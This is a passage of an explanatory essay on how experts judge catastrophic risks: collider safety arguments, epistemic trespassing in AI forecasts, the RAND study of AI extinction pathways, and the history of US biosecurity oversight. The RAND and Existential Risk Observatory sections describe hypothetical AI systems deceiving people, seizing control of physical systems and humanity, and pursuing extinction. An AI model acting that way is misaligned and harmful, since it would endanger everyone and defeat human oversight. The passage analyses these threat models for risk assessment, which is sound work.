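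That is about 1 in 10 million, roughly a hundred times the risk in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so if the physicists refined their calculation and lowered the stated risk to one in a trillion, the total would still be about 1 in 10 million. But the total is sensitive to the risk assumed if the argument fails. With the same stated risk and the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, it changes as follows:

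| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |

The first row is Ord and colleagues' own example, and they support the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw with evidence from outside physics. One statistical analysis of biomedical research estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, roughly 1–2% of drug administrations involve the wrong dose. Physicists are probably more careful with arithmetic than hospital staff and have more time to check it, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude more reliable.

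An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, which was far too young, because the theory of the time did not include radioactivity. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations, the chance that the whole argument is sound is:

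P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Specialists are well placed to catch errors in the calculations and many errors in the model. They are less likely to notice a fault in a theory that everyone in their field accepts.

The RHIC's safety report had a flaw. A key part of the report relied on an analysis that put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis was based on cosmic rays, natural particles that have been colliding in space for billions of years, often at higher energies than any collider can reach. If such collisions were dangerous, they should have destroyed stars and planets long ago. But the analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake, which is more than a million times the stated risk.

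In 2005, five years after the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began running, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence that planet-destroying disasters are rare, because no one would be here to observe the record if the Earth had been destroyed. Checking the arithmetic in the case for the collider's safety would not have revealed this problem. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument using evidence about when planets form, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

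Bostrom could not have built a collider, but he helped to find a flaw in the safety argument. The flaw concerned what observers can infer from their own existence, a subject that accelerator designers have no particular reason to study. His contribution refutes the claim that only builders can contribute to a safety judgement, but it does not show that outsiders could have managed alone. The correction also needed Tegmark's physics, a model of planet formation and earlier work by particle physicists. It left the safety conclusion intact and put a lower upper bound on the risk than before. Finding a flaw in a safety argument does not by itself show that the technology is dangerous, because the conclusion may still be true.

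Ord and colleagues praise how the physicists who studied the LHC responded to doubts of this kind. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano's 2008 analysis of black holes made three arguments, each covering the case where the one before it fails. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. If they were stable and neutral, the long lives of certain dense stars would show that they grow too slowly to be dangerous. To the extent that these arguments are independent, the chance that all of them fail is much smaller than the chance that any one does.

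Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal analysis of how courts might handle such cases, reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. That is a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one. The figure may be a correct result of the physics, but a sensible person should not use it as the probability of disaster, because the chance of an error in the physics, as in any human argument, is enormously larger.

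Ord and colleagues then asked how reliable the LHC's safety report would have to be. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives, the chance of destroying the Earth, which then had about 6.5 billion people, would have to stay below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if only one such report in 10,000 contained a serious error, the chance of disaster given such an error would have to be below 0.15%. They could find no argument that it was that low, and concluded that the assessment needed an interdisciplinary group with expertise beyond theoretical physics. The LHC started up without that further work and has done no harm, as both the physicists and their critics at Oxford would have expected.

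One objection to Ord and colleagues' method is that it could justify banning anything, since nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil will not end the world. They answer that with no plausible mechanism linking the pencil to a disaster, not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out. A more serious difficulty is that P(X|not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the safety argument is unsound, is close to a guess. Deciding whether it is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million requires physicists' knowledge of what else in physics would have to be wrong. Outsiders can show that a safety report is overconfident much more easily than they can estimate the risk.

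The same formula applies to any claim that a catastrophe is impossible, including Huang's 0% for an AI doomsday. Such a claim sets P(X|A) to zero but leaves the other term in the sum unchanged. A reader who thinks Wilke's case against superviruses is 90% likely to be sound, and who would accept Smith's 10% chance of collapse if it is not, should put the risk at 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. A virologist could lower that estimate to 0.1% by persuading the reader that Wilke's case is 99% likely to be sound. The formula is much less useful for Smith's estimate, because 10% is already so large that a small chance of error barely changes it, and because Smith offered no calculation to check.

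## Specialists speaking outside their field

Bostrom had a physicist's help with colliders, but many experts speak outside their own field without help from a specialist. The chemist Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers tested these claims and found no such benefits, Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

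The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne named this behaviour in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019). An epistemic trespasser, usually an expert in one field, judges questions in another where they lack the relevant expertise. Almost anyone who estimates the chance of a technological catastrophe risks doing this, because the causal chain spans several fields.

### Why nearly everyone trespasses

Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, which may be much narrower than a university discipline. An expert in a field has enough of the evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret it. A trespasser lacks the evidence, the skill or both. An expert can still be wrong. Ballantyne counts Newton as an expert on the physics of his day, although many of Newton's views were mistaken.

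Some questions belong to several fields at once, and Ballantyne calls these hybridised. For example, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study what caused the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs. Each group has evidence that the others lack, so a geologist who confidently answers the whole question from geology alone is trespassing. A geologist who notices this has a reason to be less confident, even without evidence against the answer, because the method of reaching it was unreliable. Whether AI could wipe out humanity is also a hybridised question, but the people who study it have no equivalent of fossils or rock layers to check their answers against.

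Ballantyne thinks that specialists who trespass on another field rarely have a defence that works. They might say that the other field has nothing to offer, as most scientists would say of astrology, but dismissing a field fairly usually takes a good deal of knowledge. They might say that evidence from their own field settles the matter, but then they have to explain why well-informed people still disagree about it. Ballantyne expects many to say that their skills carry over to the other field.

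Psychologists have studied how well skills carry over from one task to another since the early twentieth century. In 1941 experimenters asked schoolboys in Cincinnati to hit an underwater target with a BB gun. Water bends light, so the target was not where it appeared to be. Boys who had heard an explanation of refraction adjusted faster than the others when the experimenters changed the depth. But the two tasks were almost the same, and skills carry over less reliably when tasks differ more. Children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper in a classroom. People also apply skills where they don't belong. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters answered with a number.

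Much of this evidence comes from children, and a Nobel laureate's habits of thought may hold up better in a new field. In another study that Ballantyne describes, historians and high-school students interpreted conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, which began the American Revolutionary War. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other places and periods still did better than the students. This suggests that scientific training helps somewhat in a nearby field and less in a distant one. Ballantyne would judge specialists in a new field by their record of good judgement there, much as one would ask a classical pianist who claims to play jazz to play some, but nobody can produce such a record for unprecedented catastrophes.

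Experts who trespass on another field seldom notice that they lack the competence to judge it. Ballantyne explains this by citing the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who tested students in 1999 on logic, grammar and judging jokes. Those in the bottom quarter outperformed only about 12% of participants on average, but estimated that they had outperformed about 62%. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same knowledge to recognise a correct answer as to give one. Other psychologists have since argued that part of the pattern is a statistical artefact. Ballantyne's claim that trespassers have the same blindness is plausible, but the experiments did not test it, because the students were not eminent experts entering a new field.

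Ballantyne thinks experts can still address questions outside their field. They can investigate these questions without holding confident opinions about them, or they can learn the other field properly. They can also ask a colleague from that field to check their conclusions, though they may have trouble telling whether the colleague is representative. Finally, they can make conditional claims. A virologist may not know whether AI will be able to design a certain kind of virus, but can say what would follow if it could, and Ballantyne treats that claim as part of the virologist's own field.

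### What is wrong with trespassing, and who decides

Ballantyne's argument mainly addresses people who realise they are trespassing. DiPaolo (2022) wanted an account that also covers people who don't, and that explains why it matters that the trespasser is an expert. DiPaolo argues that trespassing is wrong because it abuses an expert's authority and neglects how vulnerable novices are. Listeners who have good reason to trust a chemist about chemistry cannot easily tell when the chemist has moved on to another subject. The harm therefore depends on the setting. A computer scientist who speculates about pandemics over dinner with epidemiologists does little harm, but one who does so on television, introduced as a Nobel laureate, may mislead thousands of people.

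Admitting uncertainty may not be enough to avoid trespassing on another field. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that witnesses who stray outside their field are still trespassing even if they tell the jury they are not speaking as experts. Hinton has called estimates like his own a wild guess, but other people still repeat his 10–20% figure without that warning. However, a court can restrict witnesses to their own subject because it can call others to cover the rest. The same rule would leave nobody to judge the overall risk of AI catastrophe, because no profession covers all of it.

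The philosopher and clinical ethicist Jamie Watson objects that Ballantyne treats fields as more separate than they are. Related fields share knowledge, so competence in one brings some competence in the next. Suppose a cancer specialist recommends a bone marrow transplant, which requires the patient to be well nourished. If the blood specialist in charge of the patient's care knows that the patient cannot absorb enough food, she can responsibly reject the advice without being an expert on cancer. Watson thinks that most judgments specialists make outside their field are like this and need no apology.

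Watson agrees that specialists have less authority in fields that overlap less with their own. A hospital lawyer who helps write the hospital's policies can speak about the legal definition of brain death, but not about ventilator settings. On this view, a machine-learning researcher who builds protein-design software has some authority on engineered viruses, but much less on whether a government would impose a quarantine. Expertise in neural networks hardly overlaps with expertise in the command of nuclear weapons.

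Levy and Varley take a similar position in *Mind the guardrails*. They think outsiders with relevant skills and evidence can defend themselves more often than philosophers have recognised, but only if they also know whom to defer to and take the specialists' debates very seriously.

Noah Smith, whose forecast about engineered viruses Wilke attacked, had earlier raised a more basic problem in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting*. Accusing someone of trespassing on a field assumes that someone else has authority over it. Smith argues that, in practice, a group of people recognise one another as experts and deny outsiders the right to judge them. This works well in chemistry, because anyone can see whether a chemist's methods produce the promised substance. Where no such test exists, a group can become what Smith calls epistemic squatters, who claim authority over a subject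 without having earned it. His examples are string theorists, who in his view repeatedly promised tests of their theory that never came, and a school of macroeconomists whose models bore little resemblance to real economies.

Smith also thinks Ballantyne ignored the benefits of outsiders. He cites a study in which researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to get people to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group came up with more novel solutions for the other groups' problems than for its own. This is good evidence that outsiders help a group find ideas, but weaker evidence that they can estimate probabilities, since a novel idea about how a catastrophe might happen can still be wrong.

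The study of AI catastrophe is more exposed to squatting than chemistry is, because nobody can run the decisive test. Researchers who specialise in existential risk have read more of the arguments than most people, but reading and debating them does not by itself show that the researchers' estimates are accurate. The same is true of engineers who insist that the subject belongs to engineering. The public is not a reliable judge of expertise either. *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise* (Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker, 2026) indicates by its title that people choose their experts partly by political agreement.

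### Cantrill's argument and the forecast about radiologists

Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer and co-founder of the computer maker Oxide, applied the idea of trespassing to the AI debate four days after the Huang interview, though he didn't use the word. In *Fool's Expertise* (2026) he complained that Klein kept appealing to the authority of AI pioneers and that Huang never explained why they were wrong. Cantrill argues that they are wrong because they make claims far outside what they know. Catastrophes involve long chains of causes that cross several fields, and a person who understands one link may not understand the rest. Cantrill recommends asking people who know how to synthesise viruses about the fear that AI will make a new pathogen, and people who have spent decades on nuclear safeguards about the fear of nuclear war.

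His main example is Hinton's forecast about radiologists. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would outperform them within five years. He added that it might take ten, according to The New Republic. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that two other AI pioneers, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, were on stage with Hinton and that nobody objected. All three were experts on neural networks, so the lack of objection was weak evidence about what would happen in hospitals.

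Ten years later, radiologists are in demand. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put their average salary in the United States at $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota increased its radiology staff by 55% after 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The forecast may also have done the kind of harm that concerns DiPaolo. A young physician wrote in The New Republic that at least a few people they knew had chosen other careers because of such predictions, and described the worst radiologist shortage in history.

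Cantrill thinks Hinton went wrong by not asking what radiologists do. Besides reading scans, they perform procedures and advise other doctors, so software that reads scans does not replace them. Hinton's advice depended on four things all being true: AI would read scans better than people, reading scans was nearly the whole job, hospitals would let software work without a doctor, and demand for scans would not rise as reading them became cheaper. Expertise in neural networks was relevant mainly to the first.

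But Hinton was also too optimistic about the part he knew best. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that in 2025 he said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He seems right about the direction. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours and sometimes draft an interpretation, though radiologists still have to recognise the software's mistakes. Cantrill's diagnosis therefore explains why Hinton's advice to medical schools was bad, but only partly explains why his prediction missed its deadline. A single failed forecast also cannot show that AI researchers generally exaggerate when they speak outside their field.

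Cantrill's better example is the investigation of air accidents. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board sends a "Go Team" of specialists in subjects such as engines, weather, air traffic control and crew performance. Accidents often involve several failures that would have been harmless separately, and no single specialist would recognise them all. However, the investigators have wreckage and flight recorders, and they know that the failures combined to cause a crash. People who assess a future catastrophe have to imagine how failures might combine, and even with a specialist in each known failure, they may miss a combination that nobody has thought of.

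The argument also applies to people who are unworried about AI, including Huang, who sells chips, and Cantrill, who builds computers. A specialist can sometimes rule out one route to catastrophe by showing that one step in it is nearly impossible, but anyone who says that AI poses no catastrophic danger makes a claim about every route. Cantrill refers readers to specialists who consider the fear of AI-made pathogens misplaced, but he doesn't mention those, such as Esvelt, who take it seriously.

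### The RAND study of human extinction

Cantrill recommends *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* for its careful treatment of the pathways. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published it in May 2025 at RAND, a research organisation famous for its work on nuclear strategy. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans* that they asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

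The team examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They consulted 11 RAND specialists: six in biotechnology, two in nuclear weapons, two in risk analysis and one in climate change. They deliberately left out AI specialists to avoid predicting how AI would develop. Instead, they worked out what capabilities an AI system would need for each scenario to succeed.

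Vermeer and his colleagues found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. According to Vermeer, even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Billions of people might die, but some would probably survive and could rebuild.

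The results on pathogens were less reassuring. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's statement that "we cannot rule out the possibility" of extinction in this scenario.

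The climate scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. RAND's team called this a true extinction threat, though they could not say how AI would be instrumental in it. They also noted that an attacker could combine methods. For example, a pathogen would not need to be as lethal if the attacker also aimed nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres.

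In every scenario, the AI system would need the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintained it had died. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create such a system, perhaps by accident. He opposes stopping AI development and recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the dangerous gases, better monitoring of pandemics, and research on AI safety.

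Cantrill hoped that the study would keep people from being afraid, but the study is more worrying than that, and the bar it sets, human extinction, is very high. A pandemic that killed 99% of humanity would not count as extinction, because about 80 million people would survive, but it would be by far the worst catastrophe in history. Evidence that AI would struggle to kill everyone is only weak evidence that it could not kill a billion people.

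The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation that warns the public about such dangers, rejected the study's main conclusion. It saw no reason why an advanced AI system would limit itself to the three methods that RAND examined. It also argued that conquerors rarely kill everyone. When German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in May 1940, they killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. If an AI system could take control of humanity in a similar way, it could then take as long as it needed to cause extinction, by any method. The Observatory added that the system might hire or persuade people to do its physical work instead of waiting for capable robots.

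The criticism that RAND studied too few routes is sound. The Dutch comparison is weaker, because the German army had already invaded and largely broken the country's defences, so the death toll in one city understates the force Germany needed. The Observatory also presented its staff as actual experts on existential risk, the sort of claim that worried Smith. Anyone who knows some history can assess its point about conquest, so that point doesn't depend on the staff's expertise.

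### Whether anyone can judge the pathways without judging AI

RAND's specialists made, on a large scale, the kind of conditional claim that Ballantyne allows. They said what would follow if AI could do certain things, without predicting what it will be able to do. Some of their conclusions hold up well as conditional claims. The amount of ash that 12,000 warheads can produce depends on physics and on what burns. A more intelligent attacker cannot change that, although one with enough time and industrial capacity could build more warheads.

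Other conclusions also depend on unstated judgements about AI. A machine's ability to hunt down isolated survivors depends on what robots can do, and its ability to conceal a huge chemical industry depends on how well it deceives inspectors. The team was judging automation without the specialists who study it when they said that the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down after enough people had died. According to another RAND paper, millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving as bodies for hostile AI. Vermeer himself helped write *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which reports on four exercises about a robot insurgency, where players advised the US government on its response to advanced AI.

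Canada's breast-screening guidelines illustrate the risk of leaving out the specialists closest to a question. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long* reports that kidney specialists chaired the panels that wrote the 2011 and 2018 guidelines, and that the panels had no radiologist, oncologist or breast surgeon. Leaving such specialists out can reduce the influence of their interests, but people without their training then have to make the judgements they would have made. RAND did consult specialists on the harms, so the gap in its study is narrower, but it lies in the link that may be changing fastest.

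A calculation with invented numbers shows why that link is hard to set aside. Suppose that an attack with an engineered virus requires an AI model good enough to design it, a person who wants to use it, success in making and releasing the virus, and a failed public health response. Specialists on each link estimate 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005

That is 1 in 2,000. If AI researchers raise their estimate to 0.9 because models have improved, and everyone else's number stays the same, the result rises only to 0.0009. But a better model might also help the attacker correct laboratory mistakes and choose a virus that existing tests and vaccines would miss. If those advantages raise the last two numbers to 0.3 and 0.2, the result is 0.0108, or about 1 in 93. Better AI could also help the defenders, for example by speeding up vaccine design, and the last row of the table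 assumes that it helps them a great deal.

| Effect of better AI | Capable model | Willing attacker | Successful release | Failed response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original estimates) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Raises the first link only | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0009 |
| Also helps attackers | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0108 |
| Helps attackers with release, and defenders more | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.02 | about 0.0011 |

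Specialists have to estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. A public health specialist who estimates the chance of a failed response with today's AI in mind is therefore answering a different question from one who assumes a model that can design new viruses.

The problem remains if each specialist averages over the uncertainty separately. Suppose that the attacker is equally likely to have a modest model or a powerful one. With the modest model, the chance of a successful release is 0.1 and the chance of a failed response is 0.05. With the powerful model, they are 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying the average chance of a successful release, 0.2, by the average chance of a failed response, 0.125, gives 0.025. The correct figure is the average of the two products, 0.005 and 0.06, which is 0.0325. It is 30% higher because a powerful model weakens both defences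 at once.

Specialists who each study one link in a chain of events therefore cannot simply multiply their probability estimates. They first have to agree on a few precise descriptions of what AI might be able to do, and then estimate their own link for each one. AI specialists are needed to judge how likely each description is to be true, and the virologists and public health officials have to understand it well enough to know what they are assuming.

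## How expertise on biological catastrophe is divided

Since the 1970s, governments have divided judgements about dangerous biology among specialists. They have had more evidence than anyone has about AI, because epidemics are common, several states have built biological weapons, and laboratories keep records of accidents. Even so, no profession covers the whole route from an experiment to a pandemic. The Center for Health Security (2022), a research centre at Johns Hopkins University, defines global catastrophic biological risks as developments that could harm the human species as a whole or radically change the course of civilisation. It describes these risks as a concern of a small set of scientists and organisations, mainly in Europe and the United States. Most of the relevant knowledge belongs to people who work on narrower problems.

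| Specialists | What they can judge | What their own work does not tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists and other laboratory biologists | Whether a change to a pathogen is possible, and what it does in cells and animals | Whether anyone wants to misuse it, and how far it would spread among people |
| Epidemiologists | How fast a disease with given properties would spread, and what would slow it | Whether anyone could make a pathogen with those properties |
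| Biosafety officers | How often laboratory workers become infected, and how well containment works | Who might steal a pathogen or copy a published experiment |
| Historians and analysts of weapons programmes | Why past programmes succeeded or failed | What newer techniques make possible |
| Intelligence services | Who is seeking weapons, and with what money and staff | Whether the biology would work |
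| Vaccine developers | How long a vaccine takes to design, test and manufacture | Whether it would reach people in time, and whether they would accept it |
| Public health officials | How soon clinics would notice an outbreak, and what hospitals could cope with | How a pathogen that nobody has seen would behave |
| Lawyers | Who may stop an experiment, and who is liable if it goes wrong | How likely it is to go wrong |

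Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure to pathogens or their accidental release, while biosecurity means preventing their theft and deliberate misuse. They need different evidence, because a biosafety officer can count past infections among laboratory workers, but a lack of accidents reveals little about whether a trusted colleague intends to steal or misuse a pathogen. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001.

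Historians can count and explain past cases of biological warfare, but they can't say whether it is still as likely. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* lists 18 occasions between 1915 and 2000 when states used, or may have used, biological weapons. Dividing 18 by 85 years gives about a 20% chance of biological warfare per year. But most of these cases came before the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, and the countries responsible no longer have biological weapons programmes.

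Intelligence services have the opposite difficulty, because they may know who is trying to get a weapon but not whether the attempt makes scientific sense. The Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* criticises American analysts of biological threats for having only limited and ad hoc contact with scientific advisers. In 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants, which inspectors never found. The main source for the claim was an informant whom German intelligence, but not American analysts, had questioned.

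Some useful expertise lies outside biology and medicine. Like Smith, Esvelt argues in *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic* that vaccines would arrive too late to stop a deliberately released virus. If so, defence depends on protective equipment and lights that kill airborne germs, both subjects for physical scientists and engineers.

### Asilomar, 1975

The best-known attempt by biologists to judge their own work began in 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Nearly all the voting participants were scientists, and many of them did recombinant DNA research themselves. They agreed to resume most experiments under precautions matched to the estimated danger,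 and to postpone the most hazardous ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned their advice into guidelines in 1976.

According to Esvelt, the biologists' main scientific worry was that an altered organism might have an advantage in the wild and spread. They concluded that nobody knew how to make such an organism. They were qualified to answer this question because it was about molecular biology, although few of them were ecologists. Half a century later, nobody has traced an epidemic to the kind of accident they feared. The precautions may have worked, or the danger may have been small from the start.

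The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Those subjects would have needed other experts and might have prevented any agreement. A few lawyers did speak, and their warning that scientists could be liable for accidents strongly impressed the audience. Senator Edward Kennedy later complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

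In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of local residents, none of whom did such research, to review it. After months of hearings, the residents recommended letting the work go ahead with a few safeguards beyond those of the NIH. They relied on scientists for the biology, but judged for themselves how much risk their neighbours should bear.

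The NIH guidelines lasted for nearly 50 years, with many revisions. In August 2026 the agency published a draft to replace them. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the new rules would cover all biohazards and strengthen the committees that review experiments for safety at each institution.

### The advisory board and the bird flu papers

The anthrax letters killed five people, made 17 ill and shifted official attention from accidents to misuse. Until then, expertise on biological weapons had largely belonged to historians, policymakers and diplomats, according to Warmbrod (2023) in *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use*. After the letters, a National Academies committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny, such as making a pathogen more virulent or a vaccine ineffective. The committee also proposed a permanent advisory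 body, which led to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Its first members took their oaths in 2005.

The board's charter provides for most of the specialists in the table above. The charter, included in NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, allows up to 25 voting members with expertise in biology, infectious diseases, public health, ethics and national security. It also suggests about twenty other fields, including epidemiology, intelligence, law enforcement, export controls and "public perspective".

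In October 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity received its hardest case, which concerned H5N1 bird flu. The virus has killed around half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use to stand in for people, and both wanted to publish. The NIH had paid for the work after a panel of experts named the spread of bird flu between people as a research priority. Robert Webster, a virologist on that panel, recalled in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* that the panel paid close attention to biosafety, but that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface".

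In November 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but withhold the details, the first time it had recommended any restriction. The following February, the World Health Organization held a closed meeting attended mostly by academic flu researchers, who favoured publishing everything. The US government then asked the board to reconsider. On 30 March 2012 its members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's, subject to further clarification.

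Both sides gave their reasons in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The majority thought nobody could use the papers to cause harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also expected the results to help officials watch for dangerous strains in birds and other animals. To the minority, Fouchier's viruses seemed about as harmful as the strain they came from. They also thought existing monitoring systems could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread, so the public health benefit would be slow to arrive.

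The disagreement about lethality was a matter for virologists, and the board questioned Fouchier about his data, reportedly for two hours. The board had much less help with the other questions. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher and board member, later complained in a letter that flu researchers with a stake in the outcome had dominated the presentations. Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that Osterholm wrote that no one from the front line of flu surveillance attended, although the benefit to surveillance was a main argument for publishing. He also described the classified security briefing as one of the most incomplete he had ever heard. Amy Patterson, the NIH official who directed the board, disagreed with his complaints.

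Part of the change between November and March had legal rather than biological causes. Officials told the board that export controls and freedom-of-information laws meant it was not feasible to share the details only with approved scientists. Members therefore had to vote for either full publication or none, although some still preferred a restricted version.

The board also had a conflict of interest. The NIH manages it, had funded both experiments, and funds many of its members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board who voted for publishing both papers, admitted to Scientific American that he had thought about the possible consequences of voting against them, though he said he followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at the NIH funds much of the country's infectious disease research, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". Because most members did not disclose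 their votes, the public cannot tell whether they split by discipline or by source of funding.

The board has since shrunk. In September 2026 NIH listed five voting members and no meeting after November 2024.

### The dispute over gain-of-function research

Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments were examples of gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. Once the papers were in print, the argument moved from whether to publish such work to whether to do it. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories reported a series of accidents, including the possible exposure of staff to live anthrax and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials. That July the Cambridge Working Group, made up of scientists, lawyers and public health researchers, asked for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until someone had credibly assessed the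 risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, a rival group with many supporters who worked with dangerous microbes, replied within weeks that researchers could do such work safely and needed it to understand disease.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a leading member of the Cambridge group, had tried to put a number on the risk with Thomas Inglesby, a physician and biosecurity specialist. Records from high-containment laboratories in the United States suggested about two accidental infections for every 1,000 years of laboratory operation. Models of epidemics put the chance that such an infection would start a pandemic at between 5% and 60%. For one laboratory working for one year on a transmissible new flu virus, this gives:

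Low estimate: 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

High estimate: 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012, or about 0.1%

One estimate multiplied the probability that a laboratory accident would start a pandemic by the number of people the pandemic might kill, giving an expected toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The probability comes from biosafety records and the number of deaths from epidemiology, so neither requires the ability to engineer a virus.

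Fouchier replied in 2015 that the figures for average laboratories did not apply to his own, which had stricter containment and vaccinated its staff. He estimated that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. He knew his laboratory better than Lipsitch did, but the argument that Ord and colleagues made about particle colliders also applies to his estimate. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's reasoning is seriously flawed, and the true risk in that case is Lipsitch and Inglesby's low estimate of 0.0001 per year, then the overall risk is at least 0.001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 10 million per year. That is still small, but it is over 3,000 times Fouchier's figure.

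The benefits of enhancing viruses were harder to estimate than the risks. Supporters of the research said that basic science often pays off in ways nobody foresees, which is true but doesn't help in deciding whether to do a particular experiment. Esvelt says he cannot think of a single benefit, and argues that the work has not mattered for vaccines or antiviral drugs. The majority of the NSABB had thought that it would benefit surveillance.

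In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for certain gain-of-function studies on influenza and two coronaviruses, and asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began requiring a federal panel to review each proposal.

### US policy from 2025 to late 2026

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required agencies to suspend federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research and to write a stricter policy. According to the Chinese magazine *科技导报* (2026), agencies stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others concerned antibodies and had no direct connection with pathogens.

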